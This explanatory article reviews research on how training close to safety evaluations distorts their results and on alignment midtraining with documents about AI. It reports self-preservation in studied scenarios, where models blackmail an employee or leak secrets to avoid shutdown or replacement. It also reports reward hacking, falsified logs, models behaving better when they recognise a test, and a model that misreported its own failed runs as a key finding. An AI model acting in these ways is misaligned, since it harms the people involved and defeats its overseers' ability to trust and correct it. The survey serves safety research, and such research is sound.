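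The GSM8K results are harder to interpret. The fine-tuning data consisted of 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions, and one of its two sources, MetaMathQA, was built from the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. An older model could learn a good deal of arithmetic reasoning from that many examples, as well as how to set out an answer. If newer models had already learned that reasoning in pretraining, fine-tuning would have closed a real gap in skill and produced the same scores. GSM8K had no equivalent of the cloze test to separate gains in reasoning from gains in setting out answers.

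Because the rankings agree, a model that does well on GSM8K after training on GSM8K will probably also do well on MathQA after training on MathQA. This doesn't show that training on GSM8K improves a model's performance on MathQA, since Zhang and colleagues trained a fresh copy of each model for every benchmark. The test questions in each benchmark were held-out items from the same source as the training questions, so every model could also have learned that source's quirks.

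### Index scores and real work

No outside tester can fine-tune the leading closed models in this way, so their developers' different choices of training data still affect every comparison. One alternative is to test the models on real work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its staff also grade models on tasks from their own jobs.

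*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest index scores.

Epoch marks the models' work against a list of requirements for a human employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% on a task would mean that Epoch could hand that task over to the model. One task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

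Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 166, but Astra's small lead did not carry over to the work tasks.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores can differ from performance at work. Benchmarks often compare AI with earlier AI instead of with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks, which includes training on the test task. The October results cannot show how much each reason contributed.

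Models with similar index totals can also have different strengths. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had a higher total than Fable 5.1 but a lower score for software engineering, 164 against 167. Chance may affect the work results too. The October round gave each model one attempt at each of 11 tasks. With every task counting equally, a single task that one model completed fully and the other failed completely would make a difference of 9 points.

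The choice of tasks can also affect how models rank. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering. A benchmark with more programming tasks might have ranked the models differently.

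## Training close to a safety evaluation

Some safety evaluations measure how a model behaves rather than how much it knows. One might check whether a model will deceive its developers to avoid a shutdown. Developers test the model on a limited set of invented scenarios and use the results to estimate how it would behave in many situations they have not tried.

Training on scenarios similar to those in a safety evaluation can make its score a poor estimate of how the model behaves elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the test scenarios and in 20% of other risky situations. If training lowers the rate to 1% in the test but only to 19% in the other situations, the developers will think the model is safe, and the test will no longer reveal the problem. If a model generalises shallowly on a mathematics benchmark, people will overestimate its skill, but they can find this out by giving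 it ordinary work. Harmful behaviour may appear only in rare situations, so a misleading safety score can go unnoticed for longer.

### The gap between chats and agents

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several developers in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model handles a company's email, which shows that the employee in charge of shutting the model down is having an affair. Models from across the industry sometimes used this to blackmail the employee. Anthropic calls this agentic misalignment, where "misaligned" means contrary to what the developers intend.

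In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this behavior in Anthropic's Claude 4 models to a domain gap. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chats in which the model had no tools, while the test made it an agent that could send emails. They think the model fell back on what it had learned about AI in pretraining, including science fiction about hostile machines. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this account.

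The team also considered whether later training had encouraged the behaviour. They trained a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning and its alignment improved, which they took as evidence against this. But the run used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it does not rule out that training on other tasks encouraged the behaviour.

Making the chats look more like agent work helped a little. The team added descriptions of software tools to some of the chats used in reinforcement learning and made the system prompts (the instructions placed before a conversation) more varied. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no use in answering them, but the model's behaviour on the agent tests improved faster.

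### Training on scenarios like the test

Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude write scenarios with the same structure as the test, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the model did not take the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misaligned behaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

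Changing the responses helped much more. To generate them, the team added system prompt instructions such as thinking carefully about the role of AI, acting openly and leaving final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned to respond this way without them. The new responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, whereas the earlier ones often ignored the temptation. The best version lowered the rate to about 3%, and increasing the data to about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%. Part of the comparison gave similar results with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set, so differences in the number of examples do not explain the gain from changing the responses.

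### Advice to people facing dilemmas

The team then wrote training data much less like the test. In these conversations a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure and discusses past failures, safer ways to speed up decisions, and who should be involved.

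Fine-tuning on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test:

| Fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
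| Advice, without rewriting the users' prompts | about 3 million | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the responses | about 3 million | 19% |

The last row concerns the final step in preparing the data, in which Claude reviewed each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the response to follow it more closely. Without that step, the advice data hardly helped.

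This complicates the comparison between the two kinds of data. Even the unrewritten advice came from a model with added instructions to follow the constitution, a technique that had worked well for the scenarios. The team reports no version of the scenarios with rewritten responses, so better responses, as well as the subject, may explain the advice's efficiency. Still, the result shows that data far from the test can work as well as data close to it. Developers then learn more from a good score, because the model had to apply what it learned from conversations to a very different setting.

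The model trained on advice also had the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of bad behaviour. It beat the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training directly on the test scenarios makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They still consider such training sensible for fixing a narrow fault, such as weakness to one trick for getting round a model's safeguards.

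Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but the model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations very different from its training data. Because these models also differ in many other ways, the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence of the downside of training on such scenarios.

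### Teaching through documents

If the model was falling back on its pretraining, more text about well-behaved AI might change what it fell back on. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with documents discussing the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and with stories about AIs that act well. They trained a base model on the documents and then on ordinary chats. With a large mixture of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations with users.

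In a separate comparison, the advantage of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. The team does not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program and Anthropic, tested how such documents affect later fine-tuning. A model spec, like a constitution, describes how a model should behave. The researchers wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences: one said the cheeses were affordable, and the other linked them to American culture. They trained a separate Llama model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both models on identical conversations about cheese. The model trained on the affordability spec came to prefer cheaper things in areas such as art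 and transport, while the other expressed more pro-American political opinions.

For a safety test, they wrote a spec that explained why a model should accept its own replacement. They taught it through 41 million tokens of documents, followed by simple conversations showing the intended behaviour. They then tested two Qwen models as email agents that could harm people or leak secrets to avoid replacement:

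| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, misaligned | Qwen3-32B, misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Training on the documents alone fell far short of the combined result. The benefit of adding the documents also shrank as the number of conversations grew. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B approached zero misaligned behaviour with or without the documents, so the test could no longer separate the two methods.

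Li and colleagues also compared a spec containing only rules with one that added reasons for the rules and one that added more detailed rules. Both additions improved behaviour, but explanations did more to stop the models from twisting their safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, such reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules.

### The experiment that OpenAI followed

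Earlier in 2026, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to see whether text about AI affects how a model behaves (*Alignment Pretraining*). They used 500 billion tokens for pretraining and 50 billion for mid-training. For some models, they added synthetic documents about AIs making good or bad choices, which increased the training data by about 1%.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a safe and an unsafe option. The researchers generated thousands of documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. They wrote none for the other 1,503, which came from textbook material. The base models chose the unsafe option at these rates:

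| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents helped just as much on questions that had no matching documents. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format, so the second set is closer to held-out items than to a distant test. Fiction about kind and reliable AIs, mostly set outside the high-stakes situations in the test, worked much less well. The team suggests that the main documents may have succeeded largely because they resembled the test.

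The difference remained after fine-tuning on chats and on preferences between answers. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the unsafe option 34% of the time, while the model trained on good documents chose it 9% of the time. Adding good documents only in a short run after mid-training, with an equal amount of replay, worked nearly as well. The models received no reinforcement learning and were too weak to be tested realistically as agents.

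### OpenAI's result with a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a trial of the same documents on a larger model, similar to its reasoning model o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on 340 million about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither, with no general text mixed in. All three copies then learned to reason by training on mathematics, programming and question-answering tasks, with no safety training that could hide the documents' effect.

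They tested the models on three tests that differed in how closely they resembled the documents. As expected, the model trained on good documents did best on Tice and colleagues' questions, and the one trained on bad documents did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

In chat tests, the good and bad documents usually had similar effects. Models trained on either kind behaved at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one set of moral dilemmas, the model trained on bad documents behaved best. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on either kind of document about AI safety may make a model more sensitive to the issue and help it learn good behaviour from later training.

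The three models showed no clear difference on average across the agent tests. Some of these tests measured covert rule-breaking, such as falsifying logs, and others measured whether the models cheated to pass impossible programming tasks. The model trained on good documents did best on two of the tests and worst on another.

### Why the results differ

The four studies measured different things:

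| Study | Documents | Training afterwards | Main test | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AIs facing situations like those in the test | Chats and preferences | Two-option questions | Unsafe choices 34% → 9% |
| OpenAI | The same kind | Reasoning, without safety training | Agent tests | No significant average difference |
| Li and colleagues | Discussions of a model spec | Conversations following the spec | Agent facing replacement | Misaligned behaviour 48% → 5% and 14% → 7% |
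| Kutasov and colleagues | Discussions of the constitution, with stories | General chats | Agent with a chance to blackmail | Blackmail 65% → 19% |

The amount of text probably does not explain the disagreement. OpenAI's researchers wonder whether 340 million tokens were too few, but Li and colleagues used only 41 million. Model size could matter, though no one has repeated the full comparison while changing only the size.

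Later training is a more likely cause. Li and colleagues' documents worked best when models were then trained on conversations that showed the same values, and OpenAI's models had no such training. Long training on reasoning tasks may also have weakened the documents' effect. But Kutasov and colleagues found a large effect after training on general chats, so a model does not always need demonstrations that match the documents.

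Anthropic's documents largely described one character, Claude, and the principles behind its behaviour, while the documents OpenAI used described many fictional AIs choosing between two actions. The latter also gave the AIs' reasons, so including reasons cannot by itself explain the difference in results.

The choice of tests may account for much of the difference between the two companies' results. OpenAI's chat tests included a version of the blackmail scenario, in which the model trained on good documents did better than the other two models. The companies' results therefore agree in direction on the test they shared. OpenAI found no average effect on tests that included cheating at programming, and Kutasov and colleagues did not expect their methods to prevent cheating when training encouraged it. However, the bad documents in OpenAI's study also improved behaviour in the blackmail scenario,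 so part of the gain there probably came from the documents' subject rather than the example they set.

### Later attempts to test the idea

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which the effect breaks down. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of rules or by choosing the cheapest bid. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 47.5 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, repeated four times and mixed with the same amount of general text. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both methods led to the same crew.

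When the two methods later disagreed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time, yet in conversation it described and endorsed the charter much as the first model had. A safety test based on asking a model about its values would have missed the change.

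They also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. The documents raised the large model's use of those rules from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter model's use from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described the two rules without examples of clerks applying them. This matters for safety because developers cannot give a model examples of every situation it will meet.

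Baines and colleagues also repeated parts of Li and colleagues' work. In the cheese experiment, they looked for an effect that appeared only when the documents and the fine-tuning were combined, and found a clear one in six of twelve comparisons, a marginal one in another and none in five. In the agent test, training on the documents and then on good conversations reduced Qwen2.5-32B's misaligned behaviour to 6%. When 2% of the conversations showed the opposite behaviour, the rate was 31%, compared with 65% for a model not trained on the documents. The documents still helped, but less than the original study suggested. Most of these results come from one training run per condition.

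Training on documents may work better for adding an idea than for replacing one. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. A model that learns to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. To try to prevent this, Jose and Stastny trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 200 million tokens that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged.

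The researchers then used reinforcement learning on flawed programming tasks to teach the model to hack. Across four runs, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to hack without the documents. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that hacking was acceptable did prevent the spread. Documents also worked when they linked hacking to something new, a preference for judging actions by their consequences. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents could not override the link between hacking and bad behaviour that the model had learned in pretraining. They tested only one model and one set of tasks.

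A smaller study supports the value of stating reasons, but suggests that some of the benefit may have little to do with their content. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small Qwen model to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box. On other subjects, it boxed its answers 10.3% of the time. When each training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. But an irrelevant sentence, saying that the question was one of a larger set, also raised it from 10.3% to 62.5%. The researchers could not explain why the irrelevant sentence helped.

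They also further fine-tuned two of Li and colleagues' models on harmless, unrelated examples. At the worst point, the model trained only on conversations had lost 88% of its improvement in the agent test, while the one first trained on documents had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

### Whether models recognise the tests

A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Pan, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more likely than Claude Sonnet 4 to mention in its reasoning that it thought it was being tested, and that this seemed to improve its behaviour in alignment tests. Sonnet 4.5 is one of the two models Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test.

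Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that suppressed the model's internal signals connected with recognising a test. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model then mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests does not account for all of its improvement. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it.

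Training close to the test could make this worse, because each example pairs an artificial dilemma with good behaviour, and a model could learn to behave well when a situation looks artificial. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests grew stronger during training, but this does not show that the test-like scenarios caused the change. Training on documents about AI safety could have a similar effect, and OpenAI's researchers recommend checking for it in future work.

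The advice conversations seem less likely to teach a model to recognize tests, because they contain no scenarios in which an AI agent is tempted to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4 also finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so its pretraining data could not have described the test. The model could still have recognized that the scenario was artificial. Kutasov and colleagues do not report repeating the tests with that recognition suppressed, so some of the fall from 22% to about 1% may reflect better recognition of tests.
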